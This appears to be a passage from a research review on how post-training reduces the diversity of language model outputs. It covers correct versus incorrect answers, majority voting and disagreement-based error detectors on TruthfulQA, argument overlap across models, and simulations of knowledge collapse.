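RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity, but its versions solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. In mathematics, accuracy fell and diversity did not recover. On the three summarisation tasks, diversity roughly doubled in the final Think model, according to their own figures, although they concluded that removing the reasoning does not restore diversity. A judge model preferred these summaries to the reference summaries less often than it preferred those written with reasoning (50% instead of 98% on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles). Nobody checked whether the summaries written without reasoning were less faithful to their sources.

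### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops giving wrong answers will look less diverse, and this loss is useful. To separate it from harmful narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. The comparison gives

share due to narrowing = (fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

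The rest of the loss comes from removing wrong answers. The table shows diversity in the base model and the final Instruct model, and the share calculated from those figures.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
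| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different shares for narrowing: 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The MBPP figure may be a mistake, because 38% is the measured share for removing wrong programs, and the measured share for narrowing on MBPP in the final Think model is 65%.

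On five of the six tasks, most of the lost diversity was among correct answers. HumanEval is the exception, but its estimate is the least reliable because the base model rarely solved these problems. The paper reports the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

Measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two correct answers per problem, so the base model's figure leaves out hard problems that only the trained model can solve. The two models' figures therefore cover partly different problems. Embedding distance can also reflect differences in wording, not just in solution method.

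None of the six tasks measures factual accuracy. The closest test in the study is TruthfulQA, where diversity fell by 79% in Think and 67% in Instruct. Single-attempt accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 28.5% for the base model to between 19% and 20% for both Think and Instruct. These low scores suggest a strict scoring rule, but they give no sign that the models lost diversity by becoming more accurate.

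### When all the samples agree on a wrong answer

Voting, or keeping the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%. It added only 0.4 points for Think, which already scored 93% and rarely gave different answers to the same question. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning each solved about 49% on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for Think without its reasoning.

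On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on the misconceptions that the questions test, so that lost diversity amplifies the error. Their figures support the claim about misconceptions better than the claim about diversity. An RL-Zero model that kept nearly all its diversity on these questions lost 4.0 points from voting, while the much less diverse final Instruct model lost only 0.1. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, even if the other answers vary.

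Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all of a model's sampled answers to a question appear to say the same thing. A model trained on human preferences answered 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each. When Liu grouped the answers by shared pairs of characters, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping by embeddings raised this to 79%. In a separate test on 200 questions, using the character-based grouping, all the answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version.

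When all the sampled answers to a question agree, a detector based on disagreement gives the question the lowest possible risk score, whether the answer is true or false. It therefore can't rank these questions by risk. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, even a detector that grouped answers by whether they entail each other scored only about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.79 for their method on other kinds of questions.

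Training can make agreement among a model's samples weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model's usual answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. Before further training, its samples all agree on 18 of the questions it gets right and 2 of those it gets wrong, so 90% of its unanimous answers are right. After training, its usual answers are the same, but its samples all agree on 54 of the questions it gets right and 28 of those it gets wrong. Now only 66% of its unanimous answers are right, close to its overall accuracy of 60%.

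Liu's exact percentages are uncertain. Answers that differ only in a date share most of their characters and have similar embeddings, so a "single group" can contain answers that disagree on facts. The reported rate of single groups also rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for a match increases, even though a stricter test should find fewer single groups. For answers of up to 200 tokens, the paper reports a rate of 33.5% in one place and 8% in another.

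The effect also varies greatly between models. The rate was 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, another model trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. In a lineage based on Mistral, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. Preference training therefore doesn't always make samples agree, and measurements on one model are a poor guide to another.

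The model's token probabilities contain some information that the samples don't. On questions with a single group, average next-token entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of about 0.60. On GSM8K, the best entropy measure scored 0.72, but response length scored higher, at 0.85.

A diversity reward would help with this problem only if it increased disagreement mainly on questions the model is likely to get wrong. If it makes the model vary its answers to questions it can already answer correctly, disagreement becomes a less reliable sign of error. Neither study tested where a diversity reward increases disagreement.

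### How varied the claims of released models are

Agreeing on a single fact is different from covering only a few of the available facts. When Kirsten and colleagues asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

Wright and colleagues applied their count of effectively different claims to 27 models from late 2022 to 2025. The models answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, producing 70 million claims. Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most diverse, with an effective 2,621 claims per topic, but the top 40 web pages from a Google search had 3,110, at least 18.7% more.

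Retrieving web pages before answering raised the average number of effective claims from about 940 to 1,600. The average fell as model size increased, with small models producing about 220 more effective claims than medium ones, and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same material.

Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes, which the measure counts as claims. In one analysis, Wright and colleagues kept only claims that also appear in Wikipedia, and found that for five of eight countries the models reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one. Applying the same filter by model size would show whether the small models' extra claims have support, which could help to separate the two explanations.

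OpenAI's system card for its o3 model (2025) reports that the model made more claims, and so more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. As with the longer biographies in *FLAME*, this lowers factual precision only if the added claims are correct less often than the original ones.

### Arguments that different models share

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily produce more variety. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates and compared their essays with 1,039 written by people. Among the human essays, 65.3% had a main argument that no other writer in the same debate made, compared with 3.4% of the models' essays. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models conceded that basic hygiene matters and advised moderation. Human writers also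 discussed advertising, religious ritual and cultural differences.

The gap may partly reflect how newspapers choose contributors, since editors have a reason to invite people who disagree. But that can't easily explain a similar gap in supporting points among essays with the same main argument, where 41.0% of the human writers' points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' points also tended to be general and hedged, while people used more concrete ones.

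When Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays, a typical model covered only about half of the human writers' main arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people made but only 67.8% of those that one person made. Between 40% and 52% of the arguments in the models' varied essays matched nothing in the human essays. These new arguments aren't necessarily bad, and the study did not fact-check the models' arguments or the humans'. Concrete points are easier to get wrong, so a reward for more human-like variety could increase factual errors unless it also depended on accuracy.

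Automatic evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favoured model-written essays and common arguments. Training on such preferences could therefore reinforce the narrowing. The overlap also suggests that agreement between models may provide less independent confirmation of an answer than it appears to, though Kim and colleagues measured arguments, not answers to factual questions.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

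Whether a model counts as too narrow depends on the baseline. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides how often two answers from a model match by how often two answers from people match. If people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match 50% of the time. If a model gives one option 80% of the time and the other 20%, two of its answers match 68% of the time, and the ratio is 1.36. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

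Three of four small instruction-tuned models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on social surveys. On programming problems, where the ratios were based on code similarity, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one was more varied than human programmers. Training on enough human answers moved ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as diverse as they are. This does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that matched human answers to TruthfulQA questions would also repeat human misconceptions as often as people do.

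Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the entire training data of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for the passages closest in meaning to each output. They found that instruction tuning made outputs more novel. This is compatible with the drop in diversity seen in the Olmo 3 models after similar training, because outputs can become less like the training data while becoming more like each other.

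Nonsense would also score as novel on this measure, so Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers in their tests on mathematics and TruthfulQA. They found that instruction tuning can make correct answers more novel. Because they left out the wrong answers, their results can't show whether novel answers are more often wrong.

### Training on the output of other models

Narrow output could have a lasting effect if future models learn from it. *Knowledge collapse* is a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) simulated this process with very small models. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. In each of ten rounds, each copy trained on its share of the text and wrote continuations, which the researchers mixed and divided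 among the copies for the next round.

The single model did best at first because it could learn from the whole collection, but it soon got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. The group of 16 started out much worse and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best, and the best number of models grew with the number of rounds. The single model declined more steeply when larger models were used. A varied group kept its advantage when a tenth of the training text in each round was original, and when the models sampled at higher temperatures.

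This experiment varied the models rather than the diversity of any one model's answers, and it measured how well they predicted text, not how many of their claims were true. It does suggest that using different models can preserve information that a single model would lose. But Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that today's leading models differ enough from one another to preserve much of that information.
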